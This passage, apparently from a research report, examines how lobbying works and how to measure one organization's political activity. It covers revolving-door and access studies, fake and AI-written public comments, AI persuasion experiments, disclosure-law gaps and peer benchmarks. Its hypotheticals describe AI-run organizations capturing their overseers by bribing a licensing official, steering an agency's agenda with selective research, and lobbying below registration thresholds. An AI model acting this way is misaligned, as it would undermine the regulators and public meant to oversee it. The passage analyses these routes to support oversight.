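Tracking what the organization receives is more direct. The observer could compare its contracts, permits and loans before and after an unexpected change in the official's power, using difference-in-differences as with the university earmarks. Researchers already use outcomes like these. In one study that de Figueiredo and Richter describe, lobbyists who had once worked for a senator earned 23 percent less after that senator left Congress.

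Suppose an AI-run organization wins 12 of 20 contracts while its ally heads an agency, and 5 of 20 after the ally dies. Over the same periods, similar bidders without such an ally go from 7 wins in 20 to 6. The organization's wins fall by seven and its peers' by one, so the connection may have been worth about six contracts. With only 20 bids in each period, luck could explain much of that difference, but it would be enough to justify reading the agency's records on how it chose the winners.

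Looking at a listed investor's share price is less promising. If the organization makes up 10 percent of the investor's value and loses 5 percent of its own value, the investor's shares should fall by 0.5 percent. Among Jayachandran's firms, the ordinary weekly variation in share prices was nearly ten times as large.

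## Does lobbying money pay for information or for influence?

Share prices suggest that investors value lobbying and political ties, but they don't show what a company gets from an official or how it gets it. The company might trade favors, supply facts the official lacks, or help a friendly official with their work. An overseer who receives accurate safety data from an AI-run organization is in a very different position from one who receives a favor, even if the organization spends the same amount on each.

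### Three accounts of lobbying

In an exchange model, officials trade policy for something they value, such as campaign contributions, votes or a future job. Economists have mostly followed this approach since the work of Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman in the 1990s. Bombardini and Trebbi describe Grossman and Helpman's 1994 model as a menu auction, in which each interest group offers a different payment for each policy the official might choose. Both sides know the same facts, so the deal conveys no information.

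Bombardini and Trebbi also give a simpler version. Let p be the price of a unit of policy, such as one percentage point of tariff, and let Q be the amount the official supplies at that price:

Q = B × p^η

B is a constant, and η measures how strongly the official responds to the price. The company's total spending is l = p × Q. Replacing p with l / Q gives

Q = constant × l^(η / (1 + η))

Spending 10 percent more buys about 5 percent more policy if η is 1, and no more if η is 0.

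Political scientists more often use information models, in which the official knows less than the lobbyist but knows that the lobbyist is biased. If the lobbyist can exaggerate without penalty, the official can believe only rough claims. A manufacturer that says a rule would cost it exactly $80 million might have said $90 million if that helped its case, so the official may conclude only that the cost is somewhere in a high range. The official can believe more precise claims when the lobbyist's interests are closer to the official's own, and can also learn more by hearing from two lobbyists with opposite biases.

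David Austen-Smith and John Wright used an information model to explain why lobbyists spend time on legislators who already agree with them. According to de Figueiredo and Richter, Austen-Smith and Wright found in a study of Supreme Court nominations that groups lobbied undecided legislators to win them over and friendly ones to counteract the other side's lobbying.

Hall and Deardorff offer a simpler explanation, which fits the Citigroup case. In their subsidy model, lobbyists do some of the work of allies who are short of time and staff. In a 2016 paper, Keith Schnakenberg partly joins the two ideas by suggesting that allies use a lobbyist's information to persuade less friendly colleagues.

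### When an official can believe an expensive message

Jan Potters and Frans van Winden showed in 1992 that a lobbyist can make a claim credible by paying to deliver it.

Suppose a new rule has a 30 percent chance of forcing a company's factory to close and a 70 percent chance of only reducing its profits. The company knows which would happen, but the official who can grant an exemption does not. The official will grant it only if they think closure is more likely than not. The exemption is worth $5 million to the company if the factory would otherwise close, and $1 million if it would not.

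A letter warning of closure costs almost nothing, so the company would send it whether or not the warning were true. The official learns nothing from it and refuses the exemption.

Now suppose the official grants exemptions only to companies that run a $2 million lobbying campaign. A company facing closure gains $3 million by lobbying, while one with a safe factory would lose $1 million. Only the company facing closure lobbies, so the official can believe it. The company and the official are both better off than if the official had refused the exemption, even if the campaign was a waste of money.

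Any cost between $1 million and $5 million would work. At $500,000, companies with safe factories would be tempted to lobby too. If 3 in 7 of them did, seeing a campaign would raise the official's estimate of the chance of closure only from 30 to 50 percent:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7) = 0.50

The spending is convincing only because the exemption is worth more to an honest company than to a dishonest one. If it were worth $5 million to both, no amount of spending would show which was honest. So if an AI-run organization wanted a weaker safety rule just as much whether or not its systems were safe, spending more would not show that they were safe.

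### What each account predicts

All three accounts predict that lobbyists will approach officials with power over the decision, but the accounts differ on which of those officials lobbyists choose and what the lobbyists bring them.

| Account | Whom lobbyists approach | What they bring | What happens when a contact leaves office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Officials willing to trade, even if they disagree | Requests, with money, votes or other benefits in return | The arrangement ends and the lobbyist loses business |
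| Information | Officials who might change their minds and trust the lobbyist enough to listen | Evidence, forecasts and costly signals | The lobbyist loses one official's trust but keeps the expertise |
| Subsidy | Allies short of time or staff | Draft text, research and talking points | The lobbyist helps another ally, so the loss is small |

Lobbyists often approach allies, but this does little to show whether they are providing information or buying influence. Officials more readily believe information from people who share their aims, and an allied official may also ask for less in return for a favor. A better test is what happens after a lobbyist's contact leaves office.

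### When a senator leaves, the lobbyist loses business

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied former congressional staff who had become lobbyists at outside firms. They measured each lobbyist's revenue every six months from 1998 to 2008. They compared the change in a lobbyist's revenue when a former boss left Congress with the change for lobbyists whose former bosses stayed, allowing for differences between parties and between the House and Senate.

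Eighty-eight lobbyists lost a connection to a senator in this way, and their revenue fell by an average of 24 percent. (De Figueiredo and Richter give 23 percent, which matches a simpler estimate without all the controls.) For the median lobbyist, the loss was about $182,000 a year. These figures measure lost business rather than lost salary, because the study credits each lobbyist with the full value of every contract that names them.

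Revenue showed no clear trend before the senator left, dropped within six months, and was still about 20 percent lower three years later. Lobbyists tied to senators on the Finance Committee lost 36 percent, and those tied to senators on the Appropriations Committee lost 31 percent. Lobbyists whose senator sat on neither committee had no detectable loss. Losing a connection to a House member also had no detectable effect on average, although lobbyists tied to members of the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee lost 35 percent.

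Lobbyists still know how Congress works after a senator retires, so general expertise can't explain the drop in their revenue. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues think their results fit exchange, or information passed between people who trust each other, better than the subsidy model. But a former aide also knows what kind of help the senator's office needs, and this knowledge loses its value when the office closes. The lobbyists also kept about three quarters of their revenue, so they were selling more than access to one person.

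One possible weakness is that senators may choose to retire when their party's prospects are getting worse, which could hurt their former aides anyway. Comparing these aides with lobbyists from the same party and chamber should remove much of this problem.

### Do lobbyists follow people or subjects?

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) used records on all registered federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had personally donated to the politician's campaign. The median donation was $500, which they saw more as a sign that the two knew each other than as an attempt to buy a policy.

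This measure misses many real connections. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 38.6 percent had donated to those relatives.

If connections matter, a lobbyist who knows a politician on the health committee should start working on defense when the politician moves to the defense committee. To test this, Bertrand and colleagues looked at politicians who changed committees and counted the issues that were new to both the politician and the lobbyist. Lobbyists who had previously donated to a politician shared an average of 0.03 more new issues with that politician, after accounting for lasting differences between lobbyists and between politicians.

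That amounts to three extra issues for every 100 connected pairs. The effect is statistically clear, but it is so small that very few lobbyists can be rebuilding their whole practice around one politician's career. Without the adjustment for differences between lobbyists, the estimate was higher, at 0.12, probably because busy lobbyists donate to many politicians and also work on many issues.

Bertrand and colleagues called lobbyists specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, measured in dollars, was on the same issue. Connections between politicians and lobbyists crossed party lines more often when the lobbyist was a specialist. This fits the information models, in which an official learns more by also hearing from someone with the opposite bias.

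Clients paid more for both specialists and well-connected lobbyists, but the extra pay for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists tied to a party earned more when it was in power. Specialists didn't earn more when Congress became busy with their issue, because other lobbyists started working on it. Connections therefore seem harder to replace than expertise. However, a lobbyist can work on one issue without understanding it well, so a better measure of knowledge might show a larger reward for expertise.

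### Do donors get better meetings?

Donors and politicians often share political views, so they might meet even if no money changed hands. An experiment can separate the effect of money from the effect of shared views. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, in the summer of 2013. The group asked 191 House offices, all of the same party, to meet with its local members, who wanted support for a bill banning a chemical.

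All of these members had given to political campaigns, but only some of the offices knew it. The researchers sorted similar offices into groups of three. One randomly chosen office in each group received an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the other two received the same email with "local constituents" instead. The table shows who agreed to meet them.

| Official who agreed to meet | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
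|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including those above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were more than three times as likely to meet a senior official (12 of 64 offices, compared with 7 of 127). These numbers are small, but chance would produce such a large difference less than 1 percent of the time. The difference is less certain when only meetings with members of Congress are counted (p = 0.07), and chance could easily explain the difference in whether visitors got any meeting at all (p = 0.26).

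The result doesn't prove that offices were selling access. Nothing in the emails indicated that the visitors had given to that politician. An office might have hoped for a donation, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue. Kalla and Broockman say their design can't separate these motives.

The experiment also can't show whether better meetings change policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in each group. It tested donations rather than lobbying spending, and a grassroots group rather than a company. Kalla and Broockman see little reason to expect a weaker response to corporate executives, but they did not test this.

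*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, argues that legislators need both electoral support and useful information, and give their limited time to people who can offer something in return.

### Records that could separate the accounts

Suppose three organizations each spend $1 million on lobbying. One pays a senator's former aide to arrange meetings, another pays engineers to explain a rule's effects to undecided officials, and another pays lawyers to draft amendments for an ally. Spending totals do not distinguish these uses. Comparing spending with success does not either, because money could raise the chance of success in all three cases. Kang's model of energy lobbying, for instance, leaves out information, so its results cannot show whether information matters.

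Meeting logs are more useful. Americans who lobby for foreign interests must name the members of Congress or staff they contact. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a 2019 study of 219 such lobbyists by Alexander Hirsch and colleagues. Lobbyists were more likely to contact politicians with similar views. But among lobbyists who contacted a politician, those with views closer to the politician's, or with a previous connection to a member of Congress, brought fewer clients. Someone selling access would presumably bring as many clients as possible. Hirsch and colleagues explain that close contacts screen clients to keep the politician's trust.

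Canada's register also lists the officials whom lobbyists contact, but it does not record fees. Bombardini and Trebbi cite unpublished work by Ross Hickey, who found that only 6 percent of Canadian lobbyists tended to follow a minister to a new post. Bombardini and Trebbi suggest that personal ties to one minister may be worth less in a parliamentary system, where parties matter more.

US agencies must invite comments on proposed rules, so researchers can compare what lobbyists told officials in those comments with the final text. In a study of 150 agencies, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues found that a nonprofit's comments became more like a company's soon after the company gave it money. When the company and a nonprofit it funded both commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule also resembled the company's comment more closely. An official may think that two independent groups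 agree when one is paying the other, and so lose the benefit of hearing from more than one side.

An observer could also check whether a lobbyist's claims were accurate, for example by comparing a rule's forecast cost with its actual cost. If officials stop listening to lobbyists who have misled them, information is probably important. If they keep granting those lobbyists' requests, exchange or shared political aims would be a better explanation.

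Hiring records are harder to interpret, because a former official brings both contacts and knowledge. An organization that drops a former aide as soon as the aide's old boss retires was probably paying for the connection, while one that keeps the aide on the same technical work more likely values the expertise.

Some exchanges would not appear in any of these records. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a study of Silvio Berlusconi, who owned the television company Mediaset while he was Italy's prime minister. During his time in office, companies in heavily regulated industries moved advertising to his channels, apparently hoping for lenient treatment. This spending, which ran to hundreds of millions of euros, was not lobbying in the usual sense.

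### When is lobbying an overseer harmful?

If lobbying is an exchange, it does harm when a benefit to the overseer leads to a decision that the facts do not support. For example, an AI-run organization could submit accurate safety data that do not justify a license and still get one by offering the licensing official a job.

If lobbying provides information, it can improve a decision. The risk of being misled is greatest when the overseer cannot check a claim and no one with opposing interests challenges it. Even true information may not serve the public. Bombardini and Trebbi distinguish facts that lead to better policy from facts that mainly help politicians win votes, such as which version of a rule will be popular in their district.

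Under the subsidy account, lobbying can influence which rules an agency works on even when the information supplied is accurate, so fact-checking would not reveal the problem. Suppose an agency has enough staff to prepare four safety rules a year, and an AI-run organization offers accurate, finished research for the four it likes best. The agency may adopt those and never get to a fifth that would have restrained the organization. The organization would then have decided what the agency works on, even though no official took a favor or believed anything false. If the agency also stops training its own analysts, it may eventually be unable to judge the research it receives.

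The official might also have made a bad decision without lobbying. Bombardini and Trebbi discuss research on American cities that get too little money from state governments run by the other party. These cities lobby Washington for federal funds, which may partly correct the shortfall. Similarly, an AI-run organization that lobbied against a rule based on a factual mistake could leave its overseer better informed, if the overseer could verify the correction.

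## What happens to a spending baseline when AI makes advocacy cheap?

A spending baseline uses dollars to estimate lobbying activity, which works only if a dollar buys about the same amount of lobbying across organizations. An AI-run organization might produce letters and briefings for a small fraction of what its peers pay. Its spending could then look ordinary even if officials heard from it far more often than from anyone else.

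### Spending as activity times price

An organization's lobbying spending is the number of advocacy acts, such as letters or meetings, multiplied by the average cost of each:

spending = acts × cost per act

Suppose a company sends 200 tailored letters to congressional offices in a quarter, and each takes $500 of staff time, for a total of $100,000. If software then cuts the cost of a letter to $5 and the company sends 2,000, it spends $10,000. Its spending has fallen by 90 percent even though it sends ten times as many letters. If it does no other lobbying, it can also drop off the federal lobbying register, because $10,000 is below the quarterly threshold for in-house lobbying.

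Spending could also rise. Suppose the number of acts is proportional to c^(−ε), where c is the cost per act and ε measures how strongly the organization responds to price. Then

spending = constant × c^(1 − ε)

In the example ε is 0.5, because a hundredfold fall in cost led to a tenfold increase in letters (100^0.5 = 10). Spending would stay the same if ε were 1 and rise if ε were above 1. An observer who doesn't know ε can't tell from falling costs whether spending should rise or fall.

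If lobbying costs fell equally at every company and they all responded alike, an observer could still compare their spending within a single year, but not with a baseline from before costs fell. Comparison is harder when one organization's costs fall further than its peers'. An organization that pays a tenth as much per act of lobbying can do ten times as much and report the same spending.

### Which tasks have become cheaper

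Tracking bills and rules is mostly reading, which software can now do in bulk. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract about 676,000 provisions from nearly 40,000 proposed and final federal rules. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) similarly extracted requirements from US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, and accepted 95 percent of the 66 they checked by hand. Neither study measured what a company would save, but reading on that scale would otherwise take a large staff.

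AI has also made it cheap to draft changes to a proposal, although the results can be generic. Spangher and colleagues asked five language models how federal agencies should change their proposals in 558 rulemakings. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched one that a human commenter had made, and the models' comments contained fewer citations and less first-hand experience than the human ones. The test measures resemblance to human comments, so a useful point that no human made counts as a miss. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which later models have surpassed. However well an amendment is drafted, a legislator still has to introduce it.

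Meetings are the part of lobbying that depends most on people. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, donors got meetings with more senior officials, and former Senate aides lost lobbying business when their old boss left Congress. Software can prepare a lobbyist for a meeting, but it can't supply a history of donating or of working for an official.

The other two tasks, writing comments and mobilizing citizens, were already cheap in one form before language models became common.

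### Fake comments in 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the repeal, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel's (2021) Associated Press report, *New York Attorney General*. One 19-year-old submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting the rules. A broadband industry group opposing them spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million fake comments, or at most about 49 cents each.

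The group had hired marketing companies, which filled in the comments with names and addresses they already held. One of these companies used details stolen in a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

Language models can remove the repetition that gave the campaigns away, though they don't make real names any cheaper. Only about 6 percent of the comments were unique, according to *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. Seven texts accounted for 38 percent of all submissions, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

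### Machine-written letters to legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, who wrote the Brookings article, tested in 2020 whether legislators would answer unique letters written by a machine. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model far weaker than today's, to imitate advocacy letters that students had written on six issues. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

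Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human-written letters and 15.4 percent of the machine-written ones, according to the civic website Causes. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health, but machine-written letters had a reply rate about 4 percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some were recognizable as machine-written, including one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father.

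Overall, a machine-written letter was about 89 percent as likely to get a reply as a human-written one. If it cost a hundredth as much to write, each reply would cost about 1.1 percent of what it did before. But a reply doesn't mean the letter changed a vote.

### The campaign against Southern California's air rules

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that more than 20,000 comments against the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy software. The regulator usually gets no more than a handful of comments on an item.

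CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted over half a million people, or about 25 for every message sent. The regulator's staff asked a small sample of the senders whether the messages were theirs. Five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the message sent in their name. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of messages sent without the named person's knowledge could be from about 15 to 95 percent.

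The evidence does not fully support the headline. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, who paid for it or what it cost. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over the rules, and almost 40 local governments opposed them. Still, the vote was 7–5, so one member switching sides would have produced a tie.

### How much comment text do machines write?

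One measurement found very little. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran 144 comments from two FCC proceedings through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified 131 as fully human and two as fully machine-written. (The AI model Claude wrote the institute's post about these results.)

One satellite company's filing shows how a business might use AI. Pangram found almost no sign of AI in the early sections on the company and its main regulatory positions, but flagged most of the later, more formulaic sections. Counting only comments written entirely by AI would miss the work saved in filings like this one.

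The two proceedings mainly attracted companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations, so they provide little evidence about mass campaigns. A Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) describes large volumes of comments on energy projects and environmental rules, often produced with automation and AI. Some agencies are considering ways to screen them out, according to the report.

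Machine-written comments are hard to screen out when they are rare. Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of detectors in early 2023 at close to 90 percent. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, of which 300 are machine-written, and its detector is right 90 percent of the time for both kinds. The detector would flag 270 machine-written comments and 970 human ones, so 78 percent of the flagged comments would be human-written. Newer detectors may do better, but an agency would need to know their error rate before rejecting anyone's comment.

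### Can AI persuade as well as write?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged written messages with AI systems or human persuaders. Elite debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by about 12.9. In a separate test with real money, AI increased charitable donations over a control group by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

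AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit reduced the number of checkable claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. An overseer without time to check each claim could be vulnerable to the same high volume of claims.

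None of the experiments tested AI on government officials or in spoken meetings. AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, as many officials would. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, though that might not matter to a lobbyist who needs a vote within a week.

### Would the LDA count work done by software?

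The LDA's test for who counts as a lobbyist depends on the share of working time a person spends lobbying, so using software can take people off the register. Suppose an employee works 480 hours in a quarter, including 20 hours talking to officials and 100 hours preparing. Lobbying takes up 25 percent of her time, which is over the 20 percent threshold, so she counts as a lobbyist. If software takes over 90 of the preparation hours, her share falls to about 6 percent and she no longer counts, although she talks to the same officials for just as long. If nobody else at the company qualifies as a lobbyist, the company doesn't have to register.

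Messages that software sends on its own are harder to classify. An AI system isn't an individual the company employs or pays, so on a literal reading it can't be a lobbyist. A regulator could attribute its messages to the person who set it up, but that person may have spent only minutes on the task and would also fall below the 20 percent threshold. On either reading, an AI-run organization could contact hundreds of officials without a registered lobbyist.

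If the organization has a registered lobbyist, its reported expenses should include the cost of software that supports its lobbying contacts, though that cost may be small. Outside lobbying firms report the fees they charge, so their use of AI lowers reported spending only if they pass the savings on to clients. In-house spending could therefore fall sooner than spending on outside firms.

The LDA's definition of lobbying excludes public comments and grass-roots work, so a company that reports under it would not have to disclose its spending on a campaign like the broadband industry's, whether people or machines wrote the messages.

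The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Higgins of Louisiana, would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. But it defines a "computer-generated comment" by who or what produced the substance. A person who pasted in machine-written text would therefore pass the check even though the comment met the definition. The bill would leave the Lobbying Disclosure Act unchanged.

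### Will officials stop paying attention to volume?

Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to give less weight to the volume of mail and rely more on polls and town meetings. Companies might then compete harder for personal access and push up its price.

The theory of costly signals supports this view. In the earlier factory example, the $2 million campaign was convincing only because a company with a safe factory wouldn't pay for one. If AI cut the cost to $20,000, that company would run a campaign too, so the official would learn nothing from seeing one.

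Total spending could then rise even as writing became cheaper. The table shows a hypothetical company that writes ten times as much after the cost of writing falls a hundredfold, but holds the same number of meetings.

| Situation | Writing | Meetings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Writing becomes cheaper | $40,000 | $600,000 | $640,000 |
| Meetings also double in price | $40,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,240,000 |

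There is good evidence that federal agencies don't treat comments as votes. Stuart Shapiro, a former White House budget official, told Stat News that no administration would let comment totals affect its final decisions (*Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026). Fan and Yao's data on EPA rules are broadly consistent with this. The agency revised 69 percent of requirements that drew at least five commenters and 51.5 percent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant when comparing requirements within the same rulemaking (odds ratio 1.54, 95 percent confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). Most of the revised requirements had drawn no comments.

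AI can also reduce the work of reading public comments. GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) cites Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that agencies already use AI to analyze thousands of comments. This should make it easier to set aside repeated arguments and find new ones.

But a large volume of messages may still sway a small local board that rarely hears from the public, as it may have done in California. It can also help an official who isn't fooled by it. According to the broadband campaign's internal documents, its goal was to give the FCC chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a decision he already favored.

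The evidence that access is getting more expensive is much weaker. Ballard Partners' lobbying revenue surged in 2025, but its ties to the Trump administration are a more likely reason than an increase in machine-written mail. Even if agencies discounted mass mail, an organization could still use AI to write a few detailed, technical comments, which agencies have more reason to take seriously.

### What to count besides dollars

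The most direct alternative is to count how often an organization meets, calls or writes to officials. Dividing its spending by the number of these contacts would also show whether it gets unusually many for its money. But the LDA form has no field for the number of contacts, and the EU's meeting records leave out calls and emails. Contacts also differ in value, so an observer should count meetings separately from emails.

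Filings, such as comments on proposed rules, are easier to find but easy to inflate. Present of Coding's *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes how the bloggers submitted one comment on a federal website and stated that it represented 999,999 entities. The displayed total rose from 310 to over a million. Grouping near-identical comments helps with form letters, but a language model can reword the same letter thousands of times.

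An observer could count distinct arguments instead, since rewording a letter doesn't add any. But language models can inflate that count too. When Spangher and colleagues had GPT-5 write from the viewpoints of seven kinds of commenter, it covered 60 percent of the points that humans had made, up from 38 percent, mostly because it wrote more.

The share of an organization's suggested text that ends up in a final rule is a closer measure of influence. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies directly adopted wording from 11 percent of comments on provisions they modified and 26 percent of comments on provisions they added. Those rates leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, so they overstate how often commenters get their way. A language model labeled the comments, and human reviewers confirmed only 80 percent of the adoptions they checked.

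Software that compares texts can easily misjudge how much a change matters. Fan and Yao tested whether text similarity could separate editorial changes from those that would alter what a company has to do. Its agreement with human readers was 0.137, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it caught only about half of the substantive changes. Matching text also doesn't prove influence, because the agency may already have planned the change or taken the wording from someone else. If an organization persuades an agency to drop a proposal, there is no final text to compare.

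## How can one firm's political activity be compared with that of its peers?

No peer matches a company exactly, so an observer can use a regression to adjust for differences in size, industry and date. The regression predicts what a company with given characteristics would normally spend on lobbying. The observer then compares the gap between the company's actual and predicted spending with the gaps at other companies, and ranks it among them. The steps below use dollars because US filings report them, but the method would also work for meetings or comments where counts exist.

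### Choosing peers and a measure of size

After choosing peers that share a regulator or main customer and adding in subsidiaries' reports, the observer needs a measure of firm size, and sales are a better one than staff numbers. Kerr and colleagues found that, among companies that lobbied, spending was weakly correlated with sales (28 percent) and even more weakly with number of employees (19 percent). Staff numbers would be especially misleading for an AI-run organization, which might have large sales and almost no employees.

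Kerr and colleagues matched each year's lobbying with the previous year's accounts. This keeps current lobbying from affecting the measure of company size, but it understates the size of a fast-growing company.

Companies without lobbying filings need separate treatment. Of the 836 companies in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026), 185 never appeared in the Senate's lobbying data between 2008 and 2025. Some may have spent less than the in-house registration threshold of $16,000 a quarter, so having no filings means a company spent little or nothing on lobbying.

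### Whether a company lobbies, and how much it spends

One equation predicts whether a company lobbies at all. If P is the probability that it does,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(sales) + industry + quarter

Here "industry" and "quarter" are constants that the regression estimates for each industry and each quarter, and P / (1 − P) is the odds of lobbying. Suppose a company with $1 billion in sales has a 20 percent chance of lobbying, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that the odds rise sixfold with each tenfold increase in sales. A company with $10 billion in sales then has odds of 6 to 4, or a 60 percent chance. At $40 billion the chance is about 82 percent, so it would be normal for a company of that size to have a registered lobbyist.

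A second equation covers only the companies that lobby:

ln(spending) = α + β × ln(sales) + industry + quarter + residual

The coefficient β is the elasticity of spending with respect to sales. The residual is what the other terms leave unexplained:

residual = ln(actual spending / expected spending)

A company that spends exactly what the equation predicts has a residual of 0, and one that spends twice as much has a residual of 0.69. A company's percentile is the share of peers with smaller residuals.

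If a single equation were used, with $1 added to every budget because zero has no logarithm, the result would depend mostly on which companies had crossed the reporting threshold. This is because $1 is as far from $16,000 on a logarithmic scale as $16,000 is from $256 million.

### An invented example

Suppose that peers with $10 billion in sales typically spend $1 million a year on lobbying, and that the elasticity is 1, meaning that lobbying spending rises in proportion to sales. We would then expect a company with $40 billion in sales to spend $4 million. If it spends $12 million, it spends three times the expected amount.

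ln($12 million / $4 million) = 1.10

If the peers' residuals have a standard deviation of 1.1 log points and follow a bell curve, the company is one standard deviation above the middle. That is only about the 84th percentile, so roughly one ordinary company in six would spend at least as much for its size. The top 1 percent begins 2.33 standard deviations up:

$4 million × e^(2.33 × 1.1) = about $52 million

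These results depend heavily on the elasticity, which researchers have not settled. The table keeps everything else the same.

| Elasticity | Expected spending | Percentile of a $12 million budget | Top 1 percent begins near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | 84th | $52 million |
| 0.5 | $2 million | 95th | $26 million |
| 0.2 | $1.3 million | 98th | $17 million |

The standard deviation matters as much, and 1.1 may be too low. If the logarithms of the budgets in Lincoln's data follow a bell curve, a mean nearly five times the median implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 log points before any adjustment. Sales, industry and quarter would have to explain about 60 percent of the variation to bring it down to 1.1, which seems optimistic because spending follows sales only loosely. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the $12 million budget falls to the 77th percentile and the top 1 percent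 begins near $131 million.

According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, the largest corporate lobbying budget in any industry in 2025 was Meta's, at about $26 million. That is below the cutoff for the top 1 percent of the bell curve for an organization with $40 billion in sales, so an AI-run organization of that size could outspend every company in the country and still miss the top 1 percent. An observer should therefore rank the organization against the residuals of real companies rather than the bell curve, and also look at its unadjusted spending.

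### Why use logarithms and ranks?

Means and standard deviations work badly when a few companies spend far more than the rest. In the invented group of ten companies above, the mean is $1 million and the standard deviation is about $2 million. A "normal" range of one standard deviation from the mean would run from minus $1 million to $3 million. An eleventh company that spent $3 million would be at the edge of that range, even though it outspent nine of the other ten.

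The biggest spender causes this by raising both the mean and the standard deviation, so one very large budget can make another look less unusual. Without that company, the same $3 million would be more than five standard deviations above the mean. Medians and percentiles avoid the problem because they depend on how the companies rank. They stay the same whether the top company spends $7 million or $70 million.

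On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios become equal differences, so spending three times the expected amount counts the same at a small company as at a large one. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of privacy lobbying in the EU, shows that the choice of scale can change the result. Companies and business associations differed clearly from other kinds of lobbying organization in every comparison of budgets and staff except the one that used staff numbers without logarithms.

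Using logarithms has two drawbacks. The expected $4 million in the example is what a typical company of that size spends, but the average would be about $7.3 million because a few companies have very large budgets. Comparing the company with the average would therefore give a different answer. Logarithms also exaggerate small sums. A rise from $20,000 to $60,000 gets the same score as one from $4 million to $12 million, although the extra $40,000 might pay for only a few weeks of a consultant's time. A minimum dollar amount would keep such small increases from being flagged.

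### Comparing a company with its own past

A second score measures how much a company's spending has changed, after subtracting the typical change among its peers:

own-history score = ln(this year's spending / last year's spending) − peers' median

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, a change of 2.04 log points. The median change at Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft was 0.08, so Nvidia's score, the difference between the two, is 1.96. If growth at ordinary companies had a standard deviation of 0.5 log points, Nvidia would be almost four standard deviations above the peer median.

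The increase had ordinary explanations. Legis1 points to bills such as the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act, which could have restricted Nvidia's exports. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and other companies expanded their government relations teams. Nvidia had also started from a very small budget, and after its sevenfold increase it still spent about half as much as Microsoft, so its level of spending would not have looked unusual next to its peers'.

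The own-history score can also miss real excess. A company that has always spent far too much shows no change, and steady growth doesn't stand out if an observer compares only consecutive quarters. If a budget rose 18 percent every quarter, which is OpenAI's median increase, it would grow about sevenfold in three years. Comparing spending with a fixed earlier period as well would reveal the full increase.

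Past spending nevertheless predicts current spending well. When Lincoln gave each company its own constant and controlled for size, year and finances, his equation accounted for about 75 percent of the variation in spending. But a company's constant includes any lasting excess, so the equation can help find changes in spending but can't show whether the usual level is reasonable. An observer should therefore compare a company both with its peers and with its own past. A company that scores high on both comparisons has recently moved well above what its peers spend. That isn't necessarily true of Nvidia or of a long-standing heavy spender such as General Electric.

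### Adjusting for bills and issues

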